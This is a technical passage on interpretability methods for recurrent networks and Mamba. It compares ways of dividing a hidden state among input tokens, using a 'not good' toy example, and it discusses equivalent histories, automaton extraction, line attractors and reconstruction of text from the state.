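A probe tests whether one can read a token from the hidden state. A different approach is to divide the state, or an output computed from it, into one share per token. In a linear network with fixed weights, this division is exact. For example, the linear network that halves its old state at every step ended "dogs bark" at (0, 1.25), which is (0.5, 0.25) from *dogs* plus (−0.5, 1.0) from *bark*. If we replace the vector for *dogs* with zeros, the state changes by exactly (0.5, 0.25), whatever the other word is. It therefore makes no difference whether we define a word's share as what it adds on its own or as what disappears without it. (Deleting a word from the text is different, because every earlier word then becomes one step younger.)

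With tanh, the two definitions no longer agree. The two-unit tanh network's state is (0.111, 0.691) after "dogs bark", (0.545, −0.149) with only *dogs*, and (−0.462, 0.762) with only *bark*. The two single-word states sum to (0.083, 0.613), so the remaining (0.028, 0.078) can't be assigned to either word alone. Gates cause the same problem because they multiply values, and there is no single correct way to divide a product between its two factors.

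### Three answers for "not good"

The remainder is small in that network, but it can be larger than the shares. Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 for empty text, 0 for "not", +1 for "good" and −1 for "not good". How much of the −1 comes from each word?

| Method | *not* | *good* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive differences | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Removing one word at a time | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | −1 |

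Successive differences give each word a share equal to the change in the output when the network read that word. The output stayed at 0 after *not* and fell to −1 after *good*, so *not* gets a share of 0 and *good* gets −1. The shares always add up to the total change, but *good* gets a negative share only because *not* came before it.

Removal measures how the output would differ if one word were missing. Without *not*, the output would be +1 instead of −1, so *not* changes it by −2. Without *good*, it would be 0, so *good* changes it by −1. Both answers are correct, but they are not shares of the output, because they add up to −3 rather than −1.

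Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. We add the words in every possible order, keeping each in its place in the sentence, and average the change in the output that each word causes. If *not* comes first, the changes are 0 for *not* and −1 for *good*. If *good* comes first, they are +1 for *good* and −2 for *not*. The averages are −1 for *not* and 0 for *good*. *Good* gets a share of 0 even though it affects the output, because it raises the output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The method takes a lot of computation, since a sentence of 20 words has about a million subsets and the model has to process each of them.

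The three methods disagree only about the interaction between the words. On its own, *not* scores 0 and *good* scores +1. The four-text test described earlier gives an interaction of −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2. Successive differences assign all of it to *good*, removal assigns all of it to each word, and Shapley values assign half to each. The model's outputs don't determine which method is right, so the choice has to depend on the question being asked.

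To see what methods designed for LSTMs do with the interaction, we need a network that produces these outputs. A simplified LSTM with two cells is enough. Cell 1 goes from 0 to 1 when the network reads *not*. Cell 2 is the output, and at each step it changes by

$$i \cdot \tanh(5g - 10c_1)$$

where $g$ is 1 if the current word is *good*, $c_1$ is the value of cell 1 before this step, and the input gate $i$ is 1 for *good* and 0 for *not*. The forget gates are always 1. After "good" the output is tanh(5), which is nearly +1. After "not good" it is tanh(−5), which is nearly −1.

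### Following the cell state

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, applied successive differences to LSTMs. The expected response averages the same kind of change over many contexts, while they scored each occurrence of a word separately. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Run the network and record the cell state after every word.
2. For each word, subtract the tanh of the cell state before it from the tanh of the cell state after it.
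3. Multiply the result by the output gate at the last step and by the output weights of the class in question.

The scores add up to the class's output score. The method assumes that any change at a step is due to the word the network reads at that step. In the toy network, *not* gets a score of 0 and *good* gets −1.

As with the expected response, this assumption fails when the cell forgets. Suppose a word adds 0.8 to a cell, and the next two words add nothing but have forget gates of 0.5. Leaving the tanh aside, successive differences give the three words 0.8, −0.4 and −0.2. Murdoch and Szlam found that such scores often produced false positives. Their second method therefore writes the final cell state as

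$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot \tilde{c}_j$$

Each word's score is now what it added to the cell, reduced by every later forget gate, so the three words get 0.2, 0 and 0. The method now assumes that the gates are fixed, so a word that only erases a cell gets 0. Both methods give the same scores for the toy network because it forgets nothing.

Murdoch and Szlam tested the scores by using them to build simple classifiers. They collected phrases that consistently scored high for one answer, sorted them by score, and chose the answer associated with the first phrase that matched. On WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films, paired with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers, the LSTM was right 80.1% of the time. The classifiers were right 74.3% of the time with phrases chosen by the forget-gate method, 69.4% with successive differences,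 and 57.4% with gradient size. The forget-gate method's advantage depended on the question. Accuracy was 65%, 42% and 21%, respectively, when the question asked for a film's genre, but 77% or 78% for all three methods when it asked for films with a given actor.

High-scoring phrases therefore contain information the LSTM uses, or at least information that leads to the same answers. But a phrase's score combines the scores of all its words, so a phrase like "not good" would get the same total whether the −1 went to *not* or to *good*. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the method divides credit within a phrase.

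### Separating a phrase from its context

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, treated interactions separately instead of assigning them to a word. Their method, contextual decomposition, divides the state into a part β that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part γ that involves anything else. At each step it works like this:

1. Write the input to each gate and to the candidate as a sum of up to four terms, which come from the current word, the old β, the old γ and a constant.
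2. Divide the value of the sigmoid or tanh function among these terms by averaging over the orders in which one could add them. This is a Shapley calculation, but for one function with at most four inputs, so it is cheap.
3. Multiply out the products of gates, candidates and old cell values. Products that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a constant, go to β. All others go to γ, including those that combine the phrase with its context.
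4. Divide the tanh of the new cell state in the same way and multiply both parts by the output gate, which the method does not decompose.

After the last word, the phrase's score is its β multiplied by the output weights.

For two terms, the second step is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

When the toy network reads *good* in "not good", $y_1$ is 5 from *good* and $y_2$ is −10 from the stored *not*. If $y_1$ is added first, it raises the tanh from 0 to about 1. If it is added second, the tanh stays at about −1, because tanh(−10) and tanh(−5) are nearly equal. Averaged over both orders, *good* contributes 0.5 and *not* contributes −1.5. The input gate is open only because of *good*, so the 0.5 comes from *good* alone, while the −1.5 depends on both words because *good* opens the gate and *not* changes the candidate.

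The word "good" therefore scores 0.5, "not" scores 0, and "not good" scores −1. Subtracting the two words' scores from the phrase's score gives an interaction of −1.5. The method correctly gives "good" a positive score inside a negative phrase, but it does not fully separate the word from its context, because "good" on its own would score 1. Averaging over orders moves a quarter of the true interaction of −2 into the score for "good".

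Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on film reviews in which a phrase of between one and two thirds of the review's length had the opposite sentiment to the whole. They argued that a good method should give positive phrases higher scores than negative ones. They measured the separation with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, where 1 means complete separation. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, and removal 0.58. The forget-gate method of 2017 scored 0 because it tended to score the negative phrases higher.

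This test favours methods that score a phrase apart from its context. In the toy network, removing *good* from "not good" raises the output from −1 to 0, so the removal method is right to score *good* as −1, but that score would still count against it on this test. The result shows that contextual decomposition is better at identifying a phrase's own sentiment, though the other methods may still be right about the phrase's effect on the output.

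The interaction scores are harder to get from other methods. Murdoch and colleagues collected short phrases with a negation, such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", and calculated the interaction between the negation and the rest of the phrase. The scores for negated negative phrases were clearly separate from those for negated positive phrases, whereas interaction scores calculated by removal overlapped near zero.

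### Passing the output back to the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes its central rule as local conservation, meaning that whatever amount a unit receives, it passes on in full to the units below it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended the method to the gates of LSTMs:

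1. Give the output unit an amount equal to its own value.
2. Where a unit's value is a weighted sum, divide its amount among the terms in proportion to their size and sign.
3. Pass the amount through tanh and sigmoid functions unchanged.
4. Where a unit's value is a gate times a signal, give everything to the signal and nothing to the gate.
5. Continue back through all the steps and add up what arrives at each word.

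(In practice some of the amount goes to the constants in the weighted sums, so conservation is only approximate.)

In the toy network, LRP divides the output of −1 in proportion to what each word adds to the tanh's input, which is 5 − 10 = −5. *Good* adds 5 and gets 5/(−5) × (−1) = +1. *Not* adds −10 and gets −10/(−5) × (−1) = −2. LRP therefore assigns the whole interaction to *not*, while successive differences assign it to *good*.

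But this result depends on weights that barely affect the output. If we change the −10 to −20, the network outputs tanh(−15) for "not good", which is still nearly −1, and its other outputs do not change. The shares become +0.33 for *good* and −1.33 for *not*. Two networks with practically the same behaviour can therefore have different LRP shares, which is reasonable for describing a network's internal mechanism but not its behaviour. The method also assumes that the gates deserve no credit, so a word whose only effect is to open or close a gate gets a share of zero.

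Arras and colleagues tested LRP by deleting up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences given to an LSTM that reads in both directions. When the model was right, they deleted words starting with those LRP scored as most supportive of its answer, and accuracy fell faster than when they chose words by squared gradients or at random. When the model was wrong, they started with the words that most opposed the true answer, and accuracy rose faster than with the other two methods. The share of *not* also changed with the words after it, supporting "very negative" before *good* or *funny* and opposing it before *horrible*.

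Deleting words is close to the removal method, so this test favours whatever agrees with removal. A fairer test needs a task where the right shares are known. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to subtract one marked number in a sequence from an earlier one. Since the output is the first number minus the second, the shares should have a correlation of +1 with the first number and −1 with the second. These are averages over 50 networks:

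| Method | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, gates get nothing | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 |
| Removal (input set to zero) | 0.990 | −0.690 |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 |
| LRP, gates and signals share in proportion to their values | 0.031 | −0.084 |

When the task was to add the numbers instead, the first four methods all had correlations above 0.999. Subtraction is harder because the network has to use its gates to store which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates saturate, which makes its linear approximation inaccurate. They think removal fails because the networks were never trained on a sequence with only one marked number. Removal may still have correctly measured what these networks do with such a sequence, though the researchers wanted to know something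 else.

The ranking was different on film reviews. Arras and colleagues measured the effect of deleting up to three words, on a scale where random deletion scored 0 and deletion guided by the removal method scored 100. For sentences the model had classified correctly, LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient times input 66. Contextual decomposition can therefore find important words in a sentiment model even though it fails at subtraction, while gradient times input handles subtraction but is much worse at finding important words. LRP did well in both tests, but only with the rule that assigns no relevance to the gates.

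The film-review model shows the same pattern as the toy network. Over 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the model classified as negative, LRP gave the negation an average score of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. A positive score here means support for the negative classification, so the negation accounts for more than the whole classification, and the positive word counts against it.

### Sensitivity to small changes

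A gradient measures how much the state would change if we changed a word's vector very slightly. In *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018) used gradients to study how long an LSTM retains its inputs. They trained a language model with 256 cells and word vectors of 64 numbers on the Penn Treebank. For each delay, they calculated the derivative of every cell with respect to every number in the vector of the word read that many steps earlier. They averaged the resulting matrices over a text and computed the singular values of the average. The largest singular value measures how strongly the cell state responds, on average, to a small change in the word vector in the direction that has the most effect.

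The hidden state's response to a word fell sharply over the first five words or so, but some of it remained after more than 20. The response also became concentrated in fewer directions, so the network seemed to become more selective about older words. For the current word, the largest singular value was 1.95 for pronouns, 1.66 for nouns, 1.65 for verbs, and 1.44 for conjunctions and prepositions. Verwimp and colleagues found this order plausible because pronouns and nouns determine the form of the verb. In a second model, which used fixed word vectors from a larger collection, pronouns were still first, but nouns came last, behind adverbs and prepositions.

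The method averages the matrices before measuring their size, so effects with opposite signs can cancel, as they can in the expected response. Some of the decline with age could therefore mean that older words have more varied effects rather than weaker ones. Measuring the size of each matrix before averaging would distinguish between these explanations.

Another weakness of using gradients as shares is that they measure the effect of small changes, while replacing or removing a word is a large change. In the toy network, *not* determines the sign of the output for "not good", but slightly changing the strength of the stored *not* has almost no effect because tanh is nearly flat at −5. The derivative is about −0.002, while removing *not* changes the output by 2. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) proposes measuring an input's contribution to a later state by the size of the gradient,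 and takes a gradient of zero to mean that the network does not remember the input. That follows only if the gradient is zero for every value of the input, not just its actual value.

### How much the contributions of words depend on one another

If words interact strongly, no list of separate shares describes the state well, so it helps to measure the interaction first. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, did this with contextual decomposition. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the parts of the hidden state that come only from the words $A$ and $B$, and let $h_{A \cup B}$ be the part that comes only from the two together. They define the words' interdependence as

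$$\mathrm{DI}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

The ratio is 0 when the two separate contributions sum to the combined contribution. For the output cell of the toy network, it is |−1 − (0 + 0.5)| / |−1| = 1.5, so the interaction is larger in magnitude than the combined contribution.

Saphra and Lopez trained an LSTM with 400 units on Wikipedia text and measured interdependence in English sentences whose grammatical structure was known. Words closer together in a sentence had higher interdependence. Among pairs the same distance apart, interdependence was generally higher for words separated by fewer grammatical links. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", for example, *trick* is one grammatical link away from *questions* but four from *the*. The pattern held for both nouns and function words and was clearer for words further apart.

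They also studied how interdependence arises during training. They generated a million random tokens and inserted an opening symbol that always predicted a closing symbol a fixed number of tokens later, as *either* predicts *or*. In one version but not the other, the sequences between the two symbols also occurred often elsewhere in the text, so the network could memorize them.

When trained with unfamiliar sequences, the network learned to predict the closing symbol from the opening symbol alone. When trained with familiar ones, it relied on the combination of the opening symbol and the sequence after it. The interdependence of the two was much higher in this case and rose during training, and the network did not learn to predict the closing symbol after new sequences. Familiar sequences were no better evidence for the closing symbol than unfamiliar ones, since they usually occurred without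 it, so the interdependence came from how the network had learned the rule rather than from the rule itself.

These measurements depend on the accuracy of contextual decomposition. Saphra and Lopez report that its parts add up to the model's output scores with an error below one in 100,000, but they point out that this does not test whether the method divides credit correctly between a word and its interactions. In the toy network, the parts also add up correctly, but the method finds an interaction of −1.5 instead of −2. Its poor results on subtraction are another reason for caution. Comparisons between pairs of words at the same distance are less affected by these errors, as long as the error is similar for all pairs.

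### The attention-like form of Mamba

All of these tests used LSTMs, and most of the methods deal with complications that Mamba's state update does not have. The update has no tanh, so we can unroll it as in a network with fixed weights:

$$s_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\Big) B_j x_j$$

This has the same form as the forget-gate expansion of the LSTM, with $A_k$ in place of the forget gate and $B_j x_j$ in place of what the word added. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Token Merging*, set out the next step, which they credit to earlier work. The layer reads its output from the state as $y_t = C_t s_t$, so

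$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad w_{t,j} = C_t \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} A_k\Big) B_j$$

An attention layer also computes a weighted sum over earlier tokens. It sets each weight by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. In Mamba, $C_t$ acts as the query and $B_j$ as the key. Unlike attention weights, Mamba's weights can be negative, do not have to add up to 1, and include the product of all the $A_k$ in between, which usually makes older tokens count for less.

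The sum is exact, but it does not cleanly separate the tokens' contributions, because $A$, $B$ and $C$ also depend on the tokens. In the "not good" example, let the state be a single number. *Not* adds −4 to it, and $C$ is 0 at that step, so the output is 0. *Good* halves the old state and adds 1, and $C$ is 1. The outputs are +1 for "good" and 0.5 × (−4) + 1 = −1 for "not good", as before. The expansion divides the −1 into −2 for *not* and +1 for *good*, but the −2 also depends on *good*, which halved the −4.

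Measuring each token by the effect of removing it also assigns −2 to *not*, but it assigns −1 to *good* instead of +1, because removing *good* would raise the output from −1 to 0. The expansion counts only what *good* added to the state, and leaves out that *good* also determined how much of *not* remained and whether the output used it. If *good* kept a quarter of the old state instead of half, the share of *not* would be −1, even though *not* itself was unchanged. The weights therefore show what would happen if a token's addition to the state disappeared while every $A$, $B$ and $C$ stayed the same, whereas removing the token itself would change them.

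The decay can also dominate the weights. Wen and colleagues studied Mamba models for images, which read an image as a sequence of small patches and classify it from one special token in the middle. In their heat maps, the attention-like weights were always highest near that token, whatever the image showed. Maps of the hidden states, which include the inputs $x_j$ as well as the weights, matched the image content much better.

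Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, tested whether the weights identify useful tokens. They tried keeping only about a quarter of the video tokens in a 12-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention layers that answers questions about long videos. When they chose tokens in the Mamba layers by the full weight $w_{t,j}$, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell by up to 8.1 points, depending on which layers took part in the selection. The decay had reduced the weights of tokens from early in the video to nearly zero, however relevant those tokens were.

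When they left out the product of the $A_k$ and used only the match between $B_j$ and $C_t$, selecting tokens in all Mamba and attention layers left the average unchanged at 62.0%. This score is no longer a share of anything the layer computes, yet it was the better guide to which tokens the model needed. (The experiment tested how to shorten the input, not how to attribute an answer to tokens, so it does not show that the full weights are wrong as a description of one layer.)

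In deeper layers, it is also unclear which token a share belongs to, because the input $x_j$ already contains information from other tokens, as it does in a transformer. To estimate how much, Jiang and colleagues selected the most important video tokens at a given layer, reran the model with only those tokens from the start, and compared those tokens' vectors in the two runs. When they kept 32 frames' worth of tokens from a 256-frame video, the vectors differed by an average angle of 45° about two fifths of the way through the hybrid, and by 22° at the same depth in a transformer. The angle does not show what information the vectors had picked up, and the two models differ in more than their recurrence. But if a vector changes this much when other tokens are missing, a share assigned to its position partly belongs to those tokens.

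## Different histories that end in the same state

Methods that divide a state among tokens start from a known text. We usually can't recover the text from the state alone, because many texts lead to the same state, as in the bracket counter described earlier.

A network that tracks parity is an extreme example. It reads a sequence of 0s and 1s, and its state is +1 if it has read an even number of 1s and −1 if it has read an odd number. Each 1 flips the sign of the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The 256 possible eight-bit sequences end in only two states, with 128 sequences in each.

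As in the bracket counter, every token influences the state, but here we can't recover any of them from it. If the state is −1, each bit is a one in exactly half of the 128 possible sequences, so a probe for any single token would do no better than chance.

### When two histories are equivalent

A network can safely merge two histories if they are equivalent, meaning that every possible continuation has the same outcome after both. For parity, "1" and "100" are equivalent, and all histories fall into two classes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the number of classes is the smallest number of states a deterministic machine needs for the task.

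From the same state, the same token always leads to the same next state, so a machine that has merged two histories can never tell them apart again. It must therefore keep apart any two histories that some continuation would separate. It can merge all the others, because two equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same token follows both.

Keeping an answer up to date can require far more states than the answer has values. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) gives the example of counting the ones among the last $n$ bits. For $n = 8$, the count has only nine possible values. But the oldest bit drops out of the count at each step, so the machine has to have stored that bit. The windows 10000000 and 00000001 both have a count of 1, but after one more zero their counts are 0 and 1. For any two different windows, some continuation makes the counts differ,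 so an exact count needs all 256 states, while the parity of the whole sequence needs two.

For a language model, two histories are equivalent if each possible continuation has the same probability after both. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that researchers in several fields arrived at this idea independently.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate it with a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. Suppose we start reading at an unknown point in the pattern:

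- After "01", the next token must be the random bit, so it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The token after that is certainly 0.
- After "10", either the 0 or the 1 was the random bit, and both are equally likely. The next token is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the token after that is 1 with probability 3/4.

A state that held only the next-token probabilities would merge these two histories and mispredict the token after next. The histories "01", "001" and "1001" are equivalent because a random bit follows all three. Once we know our place in the pattern, histories fall into only three classes, and past random bits no longer matter.

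A hidden state needs to keep only the information that helps predict the future, but a network may keep other information too. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines two hidden states as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions for every future input sequence. If the state has $d$ dimensions and the predictions depend on $k$ of them, one can remove at most $d - k$ directions without changing any prediction. Two histories can therefore lead to the same predictions even if their hidden states are different vectors.

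### The counting limit

Even histories that a network should keep apart will merge if there are more of them than states. Suppose that each of 600 units stores one bit, so the state has $2^{600}$ possible values. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, each token carries $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, and

$$\frac{600}{15.6} \approx 38.4$$

The state can distinguish all sequences of up to 38 tokens. At 39 tokens there are about 440 times as many sequences as states, so most sequences must share a state with others. This limit applies to every decoder, unlike linear memory capacity, which limits only linear readouts.

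Real text is more predictable, so each token carries fewer bits. The 600-cell LSTM of Ming and colleagues had a test perplexity of 93.5, or about 6.5 bits per token. If the text really carried that much information, 600 bits would be enough for about 92 tokens of typical text, or 200 at 3 bits per token. But these are averages, and a state can achieve them only by failing to distinguish some unlikely texts so that it can distinguish more of the likely ones. We should therefore expect unusual text to be lost first.

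Finer precision also raises the limit, since units hold numbers rather than single bits. Zhang and Xu show that if every unit lies between $-R$ and $R$, and a decoder must tolerate errors of up to $\epsilon$ in each of $d$ units, the number of states it can tell apart is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)^d$$

With $R = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, this gives one bit per unit, as above. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, each unit can hold 101 distinguishable values, or 6.7 bits, and 600 units can distinguish sequences of up to 255 equally likely tokens. Making the errors a hundred times smaller allows sequences less than seven times as long, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

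Precision matters more when a model generates text, because it feeds its own tokens back into its state and small errors in its probabilities add up. Feng and Meng prove that, for a class of simple sources with two hidden states, the memory needed to generate $T$ tokens within a fixed total error grows in proportion to $\log T$. Answering questions about the future does not require this extra memory, however far ahead the questions look. The extra memory is small for a large network, since going from a thousand tokens to a million adds only about ten bits, up to a constant factor.

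### Extracting finite automata

If a network sorts histories into a small number of classes, we should be able to write those classes as the states of a finite automaton. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and token.

To extract an automaton from a recurrent network, Omlin and Giles (1996) proposed cutting the range of each unit into equal intervals, which divides the state space into boxes. Their method starts from the network's initial state, tries every token, records which box the network lands in, and continues from there. Each box becomes one state of the automaton. With two intervals per unit, eight units give 256 boxes, but 50 units give about $10^{15}$. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that the original demonstration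 used networks with eight hidden values.

Their own method starts with the whole state space as a single region and splits it only when necessary:

1. An algorithm called L\* asks the network to classify a number of strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The program explores the network and the automaton in parallel. It looks for two histories that lie in the same region of the network's state space but lead to different states of the automaton.
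3. For any such pair, there is a continuation after which the automaton classifies the two histories differently. The program gives the network both histories with that continuation.
4. If the network agrees with the automaton, the program splits the region. If it disagrees, the automaton is wrong, and L\* revises it.

This applies the Myhill–Nerode idea to the network's own behaviour. The program separates two histories only after it finds a continuation that makes the network classify them differently.

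Weiss and colleagues trained GRUs on seven small standard languages. One contains all strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which requires four states. Their extraction method recovered the correct automaton for all seven in under two seconds each. They also trained GRUs on random languages that required ten states, and the extracted automata agreed with these networks on at least 99.8% of test strings on average, even for strings of 1,000 tokens. The method of Omlin and Giles had not finished on the same networks after 1,000 seconds, and its automata often had more than 60,000 states.

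The extracted automata also revealed mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One GRU trained to recognize balanced parentheses classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. An LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses had perfect accuracy in training and testing, yet it accepted "25.net". For this LSTM, the method reached an automaton of 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The classes a network has learned can therefore be much more complicated than those of the task.

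A small automaton shows that a network treats many states alike, but those states may still differ. Clustering equivalent states is useful, though, because if there are finitely many classes, the network can correct small errors by moving each state towards the centre of its cluster. Zhang and Xu simulated an eight-state automaton with random noise at every step. Moving to the nearest correct state after each step reduced the error from 0.67 to 0.19.

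All of these networks classified strings by whether they belonged to an artificial language. A language model that predicts ordinary text has far too many classes of histories to list this way.

### A line that records sentiment

If the network has to store a quantity that varies continuously, the states that different histories produce may lie along a line instead of falling into clusters. For *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. When they plotted the activations of its units over the course of a review, most of the curves had no obvious meaning.

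The whole state was much simpler. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Across 1,000 reviews, the top two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the state, far more than in an untrained network. The state started near the middle of the space spanned by these directions. Words like *amazing* moved it towards one end, words like *horrible* towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

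Maheswaranathan and colleagues then searched for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the input is zero. They found about 500 along a nearly straight curve that pointed in the direction of the output weights. This arrangement is called a line attractor. Without input, the state quickly moves to the nearest point on the line and stays there, and its position on the line represents the sentiment so far.

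To measure how long the state stays there, they approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear recurrence. A disturbance along the slowest direction took about 1,000 tokens to shrink to 37% of its size, a period called the time constant. The next two directions had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest had shorter ones. An average review has about 175 words, so 84% of a disturbance along the slowest direction remains after a whole review, compared with 17% along a direction with a time constant of 100 tokens.

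A word's immediate effect can therefore differ greatly from its lasting one. Suppose a word moves the state by 0.3 along the line and by 0.9 in another direction, which has a time constant of 5 tokens. Ten tokens later, the movement along the line is still about 0.3, but the movement in the other direction has shrunk to 0.12. Most of the word's expected response would come from a movement that soon disappears. This may also help explain why single units look unreadable, since a unit can combine the position on the line with short-lived responses to recent words.

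Reviews with the same balance of positive and negative words end near the same point on the line, regardless of which words they use or in what order. The network loses little by merging them when classifying sentiment, but this task is especially easy, since simple models that ignore word order already do well at it. The linear approximation adds up each word's effect separately, so it cannot represent how "not" changes the effect of "good" in "not good". The line is good evidence for how these networks keep a running total, but language models must track much more than one quantity.

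### Beliefs about a hidden process

To find out whether a network's states match the classes of equivalent histories, we need a source for which we can calculate those classes. Shai and colleagues used hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer who knows the model cannot see the hidden states but can assign a probability to each. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief, and each new token $x$ changes it by Bayes' rule:

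$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the old belief, written as a row vector, and $\eta'$ is the new one. The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their sources, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. With the settings of a later study, the belief starts at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), becomes (0.85, 0.08, 0.08) after "a", and then (0.36, 0.59, 0.05) after "ab". After "ba" it is (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so order matters. The infinitely many possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The effect of old tokens fades, however, so two long histories with the same recent tokens lead to nearly the same belief.

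Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token of this source and found that a linear map from its internal vectors to the beliefs reproduced the fractal. They also trained a transformer on a source with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than those between next-token probabilities ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model therefore gave different representations to histories that differed only in their effect on tokens after the next one, although it was trained to predict the next one.

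*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the test to plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with four layers of 64 units. The experiments used Mess3 and three sources that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, although three or four numbers are enough to calculate all predictions about their output. A linear map from the activations recovered these numbers well in all three kinds of network, but worked poorly on networks with random weights. For the LSTMs, the angles between the recovered vectors matched the correct angles with an $R^2$ between 0.99 and 1.

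It is unsurprising that a recurrent network contains this information. It predicts only from its state, so if it predicts the whole future well, histories with different futures must end in different states. The experiments also show that a linear map can read this information from the state. They are weaker evidence about whether the networks merge equivalent histories, because the comparisons use the map's output, which omits anything unrelated to the beliefs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that is sufficient for predicting the future, which includes a complete copy of the text.

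Riechers and colleagues used sequences of only eight tokens, from sources simple enough that every belief could be calculated. Nobody has a list of hidden states for ordinary text, so the same test cannot yet show which histories a language model should treat alike.

### Rebuilding text from Mamba's state

For ordinary text, a more practical test is how much of the text can be recovered from the state. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, did this with pretrained Mamba models of 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran a model on a text and copied its final state into a second Mamba model, the decoder, which they trained to write out the text from the beginning. They kept the original model's weights fixed and trained a separate decoder for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens.

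ROUGE F1 measures the overlap between each reconstruction and the original text on a scale from 0 to 100. For the 130M model, the score was 98.6 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally scored higher, especially on long texts, though the 790M model beat the 1.4B model at 64 and 256 tokens.

Some kinds of text were much harder to recover than others. At 256 tokens, the 130M model scored 69.7 on web pages, 41.6 on mathematics problems and 0.5 on random sequences of number tokens. Reconstructions of news text omitted numbers more often than any other part of speech, missing 50.8% of them for the 130M model and 22.7% for the 1.4B model. Hossain and colleagues suggest that this is partly because each particular number is rare in the training data. They also found more omissions in texts to which the model assigned a lower probability. Both findings fit the expectation,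 based on the counting limit, that unusual text is lost first.

The omission rate favours common words because it compares how often a token occurs in the original and in the reconstruction without checking positions. If the original contains *the* ten times and the decoder writes it ten times in the wrong places, the omission rate is zero. A decoder can also often predict *the* from the surrounding words, but rarely a number. Part of the difference between numbers and other words may therefore come from prediction rather than from what the state retains.

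It is also unclear which positions are most affected. Hossain and colleagues report in the text that the model forgets early tokens up to six times as often as recent ones, but in the figure caption they report that later positions have more errors. Both could be true if they refer to different measures. The decoder writes from left to right, so if it skips one early token, every later token is in the wrong position, even if none of those is missing. Without a correction from the researchers, the paper is not good evidence for either claim.

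### Is the information lost, or is the decoder too weak?

If a decoder reconstructs text that it could not have guessed, the information must have been in the state. A failed reconstruction is harder to interpret. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may have caused some omissions, but argue that this effect is limited because their method reproduces earlier findings, such as worse recall of longer texts. This is weak support, since a poor decoder would also do worse on longer texts.

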